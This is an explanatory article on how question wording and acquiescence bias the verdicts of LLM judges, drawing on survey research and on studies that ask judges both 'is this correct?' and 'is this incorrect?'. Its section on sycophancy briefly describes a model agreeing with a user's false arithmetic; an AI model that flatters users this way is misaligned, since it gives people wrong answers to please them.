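# Acquiescence and question-wording effects in LLM judges

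## What is an LLM judge, and how can the wording of a question bias it?

An LLM judge is a large language model that marks the output of another model. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot answers correctly can pay people to read a few thousand answers, or it can give them to a second model with instructions for marking. Using a model costs much less and has become common for answers that a simple program cannot check. But a judge's reply depends partly on how the evaluator words the question. Wording also affects how people answer surveys, and survey researchers have studied this for decades. A judge that answers "yes" to "is this answer correct?" should answer "no" to "is this answer incorrect?", but it does not always do so.

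### What the judge receives and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the judge as a function that takes one or more samples and some context for the evaluation, and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. In practice the input is a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the common formats, in which the judge scores one response from 1 to 10, picks the better of two, or compares a response with a reference answer.

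Studies of question wording mostly ask the judge a simple yes-or-no question about a single response. The prompts in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) are typical. They describe the judge as a rigorous fact checker, give it a question and a candidate answer, and ask it to decide whether the answer is truthful. The judge must think step by step and return two lines, a one-sentence rationale and a final "yes" or "no". The scoring uses only the final word, so a sound rationale earns no credit if that word is wrong.

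A judge's verdict is what its "yes" or "no" implies about the response, so it depends on the question. For example, "yes" to "is this truthful?" and "no" to "is this not truthful?" express the same verdict. Question polarity is whether the question asks if a property is present or absent.

Evaluators often have a list of questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion, or rubric item, is a single proposition, and the judge decides only whether the response meets it. Rubric items also have polarity, since the same requirement can be worded as "the response names the drug" or "the response does not leave out the drug's name."

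### What happens to the verdicts

Evaluators can use a judge's verdicts to score a model. They run the judge on the model's responses to a test set and report the share marked correct as though it were the model's accuracy.

The other use is in reinforcement learning, where each response a model produces receives a reward and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the simplest link between judge and reward. The judge sees the query, the response and one criterion, and returns "True" or "False". A "True" gives a reward equal to the criterion's weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt. In one version of their method, the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. For example, if a rubric has an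 essential item (weight 1.0), an important one (0.7) and an optional one (0.3), a response that meets only the essential and optional items receives 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. If the judge wrongly answers "yes" for the important item too, the reward rises to 1.0.

Gunjal and colleagues also reworded faults in positive form, such as "the response avoids misinformation." This simplifies the scoring, but it means that a "yes" always raises the score. A judge that said "yes" to everything would not steer training, because every response to a prompt would get the same score. A judge that defaults to "yes" only when it is unsure is worse, because it raises the scores of the responses it is unsure about. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that the training loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring.

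A judge that is good for one use may not be as good for the other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that finer-grained ratings often improved training without consistently making the judgments more accurate, and recommends testing judges for both accuracy and usefulness in training.

### One wrong answer, two questions

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses 4 + 7 = 3 as an example of an incorrect response. We can ask a judge two questions about this response, in separate conversations so that neither reply influences the other. There are four possible pairs of replies. The last column gives Hwang and colleagues' notation for the share of items in each cell, where 1 stands for "yes", 0 stands for "no", and the reply to the affirmed question comes first.

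| "Is this correct?" | "Is this incorrect?" | What the pair amounts to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Coherent, and right | p01 |
| Yes | No | Coherent, but mistaken | p10 |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction | p11 |
| No | No | Contradiction | p00 |

You can see that something has gone wrong in the bottom two rows without knowing the sum. The paired test is therefore easy to run, because it needs no answer key, but without one it can't detect a judge that is wrong in the same way both times.

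Two numbers summarise the table. The inconsistency rate is p11 + p00, the share of items with contradictory replies. The net shift is how much more often the judge marks the property as present when the question affirms it than when the question denies it. The judge marks the response as correct in p10 + p11 of cases under the affirmed question and p10 + p00 under the negated question, so the net shift is p11 − p00. (Hwang and colleagues' "acquiescence bias" score is the overall share of "yes" replies minus one half, which equals half the net shift.) Judges with the same inconsistency rate can have different net shifts. For example, a judge with 6 yes-yes pairs and 4 no-no pairs in a hundred has an inconsistency rate of 10% and a net shift of 2 points, while one with 10 yes-yes pairs and no no-no pairs has a net shift of 10 points.

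Strong models do produce such contradictions. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether certain responses gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal. One response concerned a video game glorifying violence against civilians. When asked whether it gave actionable guidance, GPT-5 answered "yes", citing the mission design and the weapons. When asked whether it avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also answered "yes", saying the description was too generic. For a response about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions, calling the response too vague to give actionable guidance but too specific to avoid it. Both responses look like borderline cases, where wording is likely to have the most influence. A later section covers how often judges contradict themselves.

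A judge can answer "no" both when asked whether a response is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect without contradicting itself. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, cite a quiz question on the five Tudor monarchs and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which leaves out three of the regnal numbers. A sensible person might decline to call that answer either correct or incorrect. The two "no" answers contradict each other only if the judge was told that every response is one or the other.

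The choice of opposite question also matters. "Is this incorrect?" only negates "is this correct?", while "does this contain an error?" also asks the judge to search for errors. Consider the response "4 + 6 is 9, and 2 more makes 11, so 4 + 7 = 11". The right answer to "is the final answer incorrect?" is "no", but the right answer to "does this contain an error?" is "yes", because the reasoning contains two errors. Chen, Han and colleagues note that some rubrics assess each step of the reasoning precisely because models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Even when both questions have the same right answer, a "no" to the second may only mean that the judge stopped looking too soon. An evaluator who compares "is this correct?" with "does this contain an error?" therefore changes both the polarity and the task, and cannot tell which change affected the verdict.

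### Six causes of a biased reply

Several quite different faults can lie behind a bad reply, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquiescence: agreeing with whatever the question proposes | "Yes, 4 + 7 = 3 is correct", and then "yes, it is incorrect" |
| Nay-saying: rejecting whatever the question proposes | "No, it is not correct", and then "no, it is not incorrect" |
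| Answer-word preference: a pull towards "yes" or "no" as a word | The judge accepts 4 + 7 = 3 when the options are "yes" and "no", and rejects it when the same options carry the labels A and B |
| Misread negation: a slip over what the negated question means | To "is this not correct?" the judge replies "no, because 4 + 7 is 11" |
| Gain or loss wording: a reaction to the good or bad side of one fact | A model earns a higher mark for "90% of sums right" than for "10% of sums wrong" |
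| Leniency: favourable verdicts too often, however the question runs | "Yes, it is correct", and then "no, it is not incorrect" |

The definition of acquiescence comes from survey research. The methodologist Jon Krosnick called it "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content" (quoted in Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*).

A model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" is easy to mistake for agreement or disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a single "yes" is at once a word, a position in the printed list of options and a verdict, so flipping the question cannot by itself show which of these influenced the reply. Braun separated the word from the verdict by asking about legal clauses both "do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "do you disagree that this clause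 is valid?". A model that judges the clause invalid should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Braun found that, in English, models roughly tended to answer "no" to both, as they would if they preferred the word itself.

A judge that misreads negation has misunderstood the question, though it may have examined the response perfectly well. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a clear example from tests of judges on Korean rubrics for support dialogues. A counsellor had ended a conversation with a summary, as the rubric required, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the affirmative item as met. The negated item set the same requirement, that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", but the judge marked it as violated and gave as its reason that the counsellor had summarised.

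This fault produces a distinct pattern in the four-cell table. A judge that inverts the negated question says "no" to both questions when the answer is wrong and "yes" to both when it is right, whereas nay-saying produces no-no pairs in both cases. An evaluator who tests only wrong answers can easily mistake this reading error for nay-saying. One who tests equal numbers of right and wrong answers may find a net shift of zero because the yes-yes and no-no pairs cancel out.

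Gain or loss wording doesn't require negation. Both descriptions in the table are true, and the effect comes from which one the judge reads. In psychology, "framing" includes gain and loss wording, but Hwang and colleagues use the term for affirmed and negated questions and explicitly exclude gains and losses. Results about one kind of framing are not evidence about the other.

Leniency causes the most confusion, partly because of its names. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses "agreeableness", which sounds like acquiescence, for judges' tendency to recognise good outputs but miss bad ones. Thakur and colleagues describe a tendency to mark an answer "correct" when in doubt. Either pattern could come from a judge that says "yes" too readily or from one with low standards. Telling the two apart requires asking the opposite question, "Is this answer incorrect?", to which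 a judge with low standards would consistently say "no". A later section makes this comparison.

### Why this is not sycophancy

Sycophancy here means sycophantic agreement, which *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines as affirming a user's stated beliefs or preferences too much, often at the cost of accuracy. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model answers 5, although it answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion.

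Acquiescence differs from sycophancy in that the judge has no user to please. The question "Is this incorrect?" contains a proposition, but nobody has endorsed it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes how tests of sycophancy typically vary what the user signals and check whether the model's judgment follows, whereas tests of acquiescence vary the question and don't involve a user's views.

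Acquiescence and sycophancy can look alike. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, respond to users who held opposite opinions. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it mostly agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. Such a yes-yes pair fits either explanation on its own. But the same model agreed with plainly false claims, such as a flat Earth, less than 6% of the time, so it was not saying "yes" to everything. An experimenter can also delete the words "I think" and give the model the bare statement, as Buchan did in a check with a neutral prompt. If the model still agrees, it can hardly be deferring to the user's opinion.

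Sycophancy may be less cleanly separated from ordinary agreement inside the model. Buchan tried to suppress sycophancy by adding a direction to the model's internal activity, computed by subtracting its activity when agreeing from its activity when disagreeing. This reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, which suggests that correcting for deference can slightly bias a model towards answering "no".

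### Counting a judge's mistakes

The paired test shows whether a judge contradicts itself. To find out whether it is right, someone has to supply true labels, usually by having people mark a sample. Here are invented counts for a hundred responses:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Bad responses | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The true positive rate is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, here 87 out of 90, or about 97%. The true negative rate is the share of bad responses that it rejects, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The eight bad responses it accepts are false acceptances. Overall, the judge is right about 89 of the 100 responses, one fewer than if it had accepted everything. Jain and colleagues found similar rates among judges of programming feedback, with true positive rates above 96% and true negative rates mostly below 25%,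 on a set where only about 7.5% of the outputs were bad.

Lee and colleagues give the formula for what such a judge does to a reported score. Write *a* for the model's real accuracy, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate. The expected share of responses marked correct is

(TPR + TNR − 1) × *a* + (1 − TNR).

With the rates above, a model whose real accuracy is 90% scores 95%, and one whose real accuracy is 60% scores 90%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 5, so a careless reader would conclude that the models are about equally good.

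Both rates depend on the question as well as the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with whatever the question proposes on a random tenth of items and judges the rest correctly. When asked "is this correct?", it accepts all the good responses and a tenth of the bad ones, so it looks slightly lenient. When asked "is this incorrect?", it rejects all the bad responses and a tenth of the good ones, so it looks slightly harsh.

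## What has survey research found about people who say yes?

Research on yes-saying began with tests rather than opinion polls. In papers published in 1946 and 1950, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described "response sets", which are habits of answering that depend on a test's form rather than its content. *Response Sets*, a later overview from the Educational Testing Service, lists acquiescence among them, alongside a readiness to gamble and a preference for speed over accuracy. Acquiescence can distort scores because a pupil who marks every doubtful statement "true" scores higher when more of the statements are true.

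According to Messick's *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), early researchers understood acquiescence as agreeing with items when unsure how to answer, perhaps because one lacks the knowledge or can't tell what the item means. They later distinguished a second tendency, accepting all sorts of traits as descriptions of oneself. Someone with this tendency might accept both "cheerful" and "gloomy" but reject "not cheerful", so a test with opposite adjectives and a test with the word "not" can give different results for the same person.

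The problem became more serious when psychologists measured attitudes by counting agreements. The early authoritarianism scales scored every item in the same direction, so a person who agreed with everything came out as highly authoritarian. In *The American Voter* (1960), Campbell and colleagues showed that an apparent link between low education and authoritarianism arose because less educated people were more inclined to agree.

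Survey researchers then adopted a cleaner test, the split ballot, in which random halves of a sample receive different wordings of the same question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected many such experiments in a 1981 book. In one, from the 1974 General Social Survey, half the respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement about women in politics, and the other half chose between balanced alternatives. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the wording changed the answers in 1974 and that a 1982 repeat generally gave the same result.

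### How large is the effect?

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged results from several kinds of study. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across eight others, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than picked that view when they had to choose between two. Across seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimated the average effect at about 10% and found comparable evidence for true/false and yes/no questions.

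The last pair of figures gives an inconsistency rate of 32% but a net shift of only 12 points. The 10-point figure is also a gap between two wordings, so if the pull towards agreement is equally strong under both, each wording is off by about 5 points.

Some evidence suggests that people favour agreeing even when there is nothing to agree with. Krosnick describes experiments in which people saw the options "agree" and "disagree" but no questions, and had to guess which answers the experimenter had in mind. They guessed "agree" much more often.

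The best-known recent experiments concern political rumours. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions, most of them about facts or conspiracy theories. For each question, chance decided whether a respondent saw the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". The share who call the first true should match the share who call the second false. It usually didn't:

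| Statement (abridged) | Agreed with it | Disagreed with its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| In a debate, Trump would not say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

All but one of the 53 gaps were in this direction. The first statement in the table is true, so the bias made respondents look better informed than they were. For a false rumour, it makes them look more gullible. The rarer the belief, the larger the share of its apparent support that may come only from a tendency to agree.

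Some of these opposites are loose, but that does not explain the bias. For example, the opposite of the third statement was that candidates "need not" accept the result, and a person could coherently hold that they should accept it but don't have to. Hill and Roberts found that the bias averaged 8.9 points in the 35 pairs that differed in little more than the word "not", compared with 7.3 points in the looser pairs.

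A better objection is that some respondents were not paying attention or were lying about who they were. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated part of the experiment in August 2025 with two commercial panels. On the cheaper one, the marketplace that Hill and Roberts had used for the original questions, the gap between wordings was about 12 points, close to the original 15. On a more carefully maintained panel of 3,036 people, it was about 5 points. Wording still mattered there, but inattentive or dishonest respondents seem to account for at least half of the effect on the cheaper panel.

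### Why do people agree?

Krosnick sets out three families of explanation, and they predict different things.

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, arguing that some people are agreeable in general, including when they answer questionnaires. People who acquiesce do tend to be more extraverted and cooperative, but the correlations are weak, and most studies that looked for a link with conformity failed to find one. Sociologists have preferred to explain acquiescence by deference, in which respondents see the researcher as a social superior and go along with what the researcher seems to assert. If so, people of lower status should agree more. Some studies found this, but just as many did not. Acquiescence is also more common over the telephone than face to face, which is the opposite of what one would expect if politeness to the interviewer were the main cause.

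Krosnick's own explanation is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that is good enough. To answer a question properly, a person has to interpret it, search memory, combine what they find into a judgment and choose the matching option. When given an assertion, most people start by looking for reasons to agree. In weak satisficing, they tire before they get to the reasons against it, so they agree. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and agree because it is easy and polite.

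Satisficing predicts more agreement when the question is hard and when the respondent is less able or less motivated. Krosnick cites studies supporting each prediction, which found that agreement rises with difficulty and fatigue, among people with more limited cognitive skills or a dislike of thinking, and when researchers encourage guessing. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* adds that acquiescence is stronger in fast, spontaneous answers. But Krosnick also reports that, contrary to prediction, people who care less about a topic or are less confident in their opinion do not acquiesce more.

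In a newer experiment, Hill and Roberts paid some respondents for correct answers and still found similar levels of bias. This is a problem for explanations based on lack of effort, though the payments may have been too small to matter, or the respondents may not have known the answers. The evidence on education is also unclear. Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as satisficing predicts. But the survey vendor had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and with those values removed, the result reversed and the most educated appeared to acquiesce most. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found the same pattern on the marketplace panel but no relation with education on the better panel, and concluded that careless and fraudulent answers had produced the pattern. Respondents who falsely claim a postgraduate degree are probably also not reading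 the questions closely, which would make the most educated group appear more acquiescent.

Another explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it takes a second step and extra work. Knowles and Condon (1999) applied this idea to questionnaires. *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* (Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, 2024) describes their experiment, in which participants saw 50 pairs of opposite personality traits and answered "It's me" or "It's not me" to each trait. A perfectly consistent person would say "It's me" to 50 of the 100 traits. People said it more often when the experimenters gave them a heavier mental load, and they took longer to say "It's not me".

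Both results follow from the two-step account. If something interrupts a person between the steps, only the first takes effect, so load should produce agreement rather than random error. A "no" should also take longer than a "yes" because it requires both steps.

Hu and colleagues used a foreign language to add cognitive load. Across three experiments, 413 native Italian speakers judged whether each of 100 traits described them, in either Italian or English. In the second and third experiments, which excluded words the participants did not know, people answered "It's me" more often in English. The first experiment, which did not record which words they knew, showed no significant difference. In all three, participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the gap was larger in English.

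This fits the two-step account well, but it doesn't rule out satisficing. A person who looks for reasons to agree first, and for reasons to disagree only afterwards, will also be slow to say "no" and will also agree more under load. Krosnick cites Gilbert's work in support of satisficing. The two accounts make different predictions about motivation. Paying people or holding them to account should help even when their minds are busy if they agree because they can't be bothered to finish thinking, but not if they lack the mental capacity to reject the statement at that moment. The payments in Hill and Roberts' surveys bear on this only indirectly, because those experiments did not vary mental load.

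### Is the response style a myth?

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer called acquiescence a "great response-style myth". Different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with each other. If it were a style, meaning a lasting trait, someone who says "yes" too often on one questionnaire should do the same on another.

Much of the earlier evidence came from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true/false questionnaire used in clinical psychology, and some of it proved unreliable. Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, examined the test's original item pool and found that an item's content was strongly related to whether "true" or "false" was the scored answer. If most items about one kind of complaint are scored when answered "true", people who really have that complaint will answer "true" often and look like yes-sayers.

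Rorer's opponents conceded part of his argument. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* accepts that response bias is not a major factor on the MMPI but maintains that it is on authoritarianism scales, whose items are ambiguous and all scored in one direction. It argues that people fall back on the bias when they are uncertain, which is close to the original idea. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005) makes a more practical argument. However the measures correlate with each other, acquiescence also correlates with other variables, so any finding from a scale worded in one direction has two possible explanations, and failing to rule one out in advance is careless.

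The averages in Krosnick's review suggest that Rorer was largely right about the trait. Within one large and varied set of statements, the tendency to agree is fairly reliable (0.65). It is stable over a month (0.75), but its stability falls to about 0.35 over four years. Between sets of questions on different subjects, acquiescence correlates at 0.34 for agree/disagree questions (about 12% shared variation, the square of the correlation) and only 0.16 for yes/no questions (under 3%). Later work has not fully settled the matter. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, cite some studies that found the tendency stable over months or even years and others that found rather little consistency.

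These findings don't undermine the split-ballot results. When researchers assign wordings at random, the two groups have the same mix of personalities, so a 10-point gap between them has to come from the wording. The effect can be real on average even if nobody is a yes-sayer by nature. But the findings do mean that a researcher can't use one questionnaire to identify yes-sayers and then correct their answers to another.

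### Forbidding and not allowing

The most famous pair of opposite questions shows nay-saying, the reverse of acquiescence. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported asking one group of Americans "Do you think the government should allow public speeches against democracy?" and another group whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first group opposed the speeches by answering "no", but only 54% of the second group opposed them by answering "yes".

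Holleman's *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999) combined the forbid/allow experiments done since 1940. The asymmetry held up across questions and experiments and was large on average, but it varied so widely that some individual studies can be expected to show the opposite.

The gap has two main explanations, and neither assumes that respondents have a general urge to say "no". In the older one, indifferent respondents produce the gap because they want neither to forbid something nor to endorse it by allowing it. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* argues for this explanation and reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* argues instead that people consult the same attitude under both wordings but translate it into different answers, so neither question is the biased one. Answering "yes" to forbidding is drastic, so a person who mildly dislikes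 the speeches may decline both to forbid and to allow them.

A question's wording may sometimes change how people think about an issue, as well as how they answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* compares the difference between "forbid" and "allow" to the difference between asking people which option they would reject and which they would choose. In three experiments with 655 people, participants read arguments on both sides, and those who considered forbidding something moved further from their initial opinion than those who considered allowing it. This is hard to explain if the verb affects only the final choice between "yes" and "no".

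Other pairs of opposites show the same effect as forbid and allow. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, ran twelve experiments with about 200 people each, in which readers rated a text on 13 pairs of adjectives. For five of the pairs, readers were more likely to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text 0.59 of a point more personal, on a roughly seven-point scale, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The differences between experiments were larger, with a standard deviation of 0.81. The other eight pairs showed no effect that held across the experiments.

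But Kamoen and colleagues also note that most earlier studies of other contrasts had found yes-saying. In one, people were more likely to agree that unit pricing is beneficial to most consumers than to disagree that it is not beneficial. Seven of the twelve statements tested showed this pattern. So the direction of the effect depends on the words, and a pair such as "forbid" and "allow" is a poor test of acquiescence because a person can coherently reject both.

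### Why people get negated items wrong

Questionnaires often include items worded in the opposite direction from the rest, partly to detect people who tend to agree with any statement. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) collects studies of children and adults in several countries, which flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering these items in a way that contradicted their other answers.

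Not all of these people are necessarily yes-sayers, because respondents can make mistakes for several reasons. *Misresponse to survey questions*, by Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, separates three features of an item that researchers often confuse, each of which can cause its own errors: whether the item is reversed, whether it contains a negation, and whether it uses the opposite idea. If most of a scale asks whether people are talkative, "I am not talkative" is reversed and negated. "I am quiet" is reversed and uses the opposite idea, but contains no negation. "I am not quiet" contains a negation but isn't reversed.

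One cause of acquiescence is inattention. After several items worded in the same direction, a person may stop reading closely and keep ticking the same column. Another cause is that people tend to recall experiences that match the item they are reading. A person who has had plenty of quiet evenings and plenty of talkative ones can therefore sincerely agree with both "I am quiet" and "I am talkative."

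Swain and colleagues (2008) drew attention to a third cause, the difficulty of checking negated items. A talkative person who reads "I am not talkative" has to think of being talkative, see that it fits, apply the "not", conclude that the statement is false, and then disagree with a denial. If they lose track of the "not", they give the opposite of the answer they intended.

This slip makes a talkative person look like a yes-sayer and a quiet person look like a nay-sayer. It may account for some of the 22% and 10% in Krosnick's averages, but we can't tell how much from the totals alone.

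### What survey designers do about it

The traditional remedy is a balanced scale, in which half the items count towards the trait when the respondent agrees and half when the respondent disagrees. Someone who agrees with all ten items of such a scale scores 5, not 10. This stops yes-sayers from scoring at one extreme, but it doesn't reveal what they think, and the middling score it gives them may be wrong.

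Hill and Roberts offer a version for single questions. Let *b* be the share of people who hold a belief and *d* the bias. The affirmed question measures *b* + *d* and the negated one *b* − *d*, so the average of the two is *b* and half their difference is *d*. For the statement about the FBI director, this gives a corrected share of 43% and a bias of 21 points.

The correction assumes that the bias is equally large under both wordings. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that they have not tested this, and they advise researchers to also report the two versions separately. One reason to doubt the assumption is that some respondents misread negations, which affects only the negated version. Suppose that 80% of people hold a belief, nobody acquiesces, and 10% of respondents overlook the "not". The estimated share who hold the belief is then 80% from the affirmed question and 74% from the negated one.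 The correction estimates that share at 77% and acquiescence at 3 points, although the true values are 80% and zero.

Reversed items cause problems in longer scales too. In *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) warn that they can lower a scale's reliability, and that even a small group of careless readers can make a scale that measures one thing seem to measure several. Statistical correction is not a dependable solution, since *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* found that modelling the wording effects failed to recover people's true scores. Weijters and Baumgartner still recommend using reversed items cautiously, because they control for acquiescence and make people less likely to answer without thinking.

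The alternative to agree/disagree questions is to offer item-specific options, which are answers that describe the thing being asked about. Instead of asking whether people agree that "my overall health is excellent", the researcher asks how good their health is and offers answers from "excellent" to "poor". Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) compared the two formats in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* and found that the item-specific answers were of better quality. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, examined the American National Election Study, which had recently adopted item-specific options, and found little evidence that they were more reliable or more valid.

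These results conflict less than they seem to. A question can be free of acquiescence and still measure an attitude badly for other reasons, and a person who wants an easy answer will find one in any format. Krosnick's review shows that people choosing from a list favour the early options when they read them and mostly favour the late ones when they hear them. Item-specific options remove the assertion that a person could simply agree with, but their order can still bias the answer.

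How a researcher balances a question also matters. Schuman and Presser found that adding a phrase such as "or oppose" to a question that already implied the alternative made little if any difference. Krosnick reports larger effects from replacing agree-disagree questions with a choice between two stated views. Hill and Roberts tried their own multiple-choice format and did not find it better than their correction.

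Researchers can test several of these predictions on language models. For example, they can test whether a model agrees more often when the question is harder, when the person asking seems to have more authority, or when the question contains a "not". But fatigue and a wish to save effort have no obvious counterpart in a model that answers each question in a fresh conversation.

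## Do judges agree more when asked "is this correct?" than "is this incorrect?"

Some judges do, and others lean the opposite way. Hwang and colleagues asked 14 judges both affirmed and negated questions. For most of the larger judges, the wording changed the share of items judged to have a property by one to five percentage points. Llama models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, while OpenAI's models tended to reject it.

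In a split ballot each person sees only one wording, but here every judge received both questions about each of 3,300 items.

### Four pairs of questions

| Task | Items | Affirmed question | Negated question | What "yes" to the affirmed question means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? | The answer is good |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? | The response is bad |
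| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? | The text is bad |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? | The text is good |

The items came from public test sets. The truthfulness items were answer options from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. The jailbreak items came from JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to make a model help with something prohibited. The toxicity items came from the Jigsaw dataset, and the grammar items from CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English.

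The rest of the prompt stayed the same under both wordings. For example, the judge was a "strict safety evaluator" in both versions of the jailbreak task. That description might make the judge harsher, but it can't explain why the judge gives contradictory answers to the two questions.

The last column of the table matters because a judge biased towards answering "yes" will accept too many answers as truthful, which looks lenient, and label too many texts toxic, which looks harsh. A score that combines the four tasks therefore can't show whether a judge is lenient.

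### How often judges contradict themselves

Hwang and colleagues report the following inconsistency rates, in per cent. The average gives each task equal weight.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
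| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
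| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

The numbers after the Llama and Qwen names are sizes in billions of parameters. Larger models mostly do better, but not always. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A judge that guessed at random would give the same answer to "correct?" and "incorrect?" about half the time, for an inconsistency rate of about 50%. Llama 3.2 1B did much worse than guessing on grammar, with a rate of 92%, either because it kept repeating a word or because it ignored the prefix "in-".

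If every item has exactly one right label, each contradictory pair contains one wrong verdict. A judge's error rate, averaged over the two wordings, is therefore at least half its inconsistency rate. For GPT-5 on truthfulness, that means at least 2.8% of its verdicts are wrong. The true figure may be much higher, because a judge can also be wrong under both wordings.

The contradictions also appear in the judges' reasoning. In the charity case described earlier, GPT-5 cited "only vague, high-level descriptions" when asked one question and "a specific tactic" when asked the other. Hwang and colleagues call this post hoc rationalisation. But the prompt asked for the rationale before the answer, so the judge may instead have focused on different features of the response depending on the question. The written rationales can't show which explanation is right, because GPT-5 also reasons privately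 before it writes anything.

### Is it only noise, or any change of wording?

A judge can give different answers to the same prompt. Hwang and colleagues checked this for only one judge, GPT-5-mini. They ran it three times on the same prompts, and its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs differ, so two runs would disagree on about 0.5% of items. GPT-5-mini's inconsistency rate across the two wordings was about ten times that, so randomness explains little of the inconsistency.

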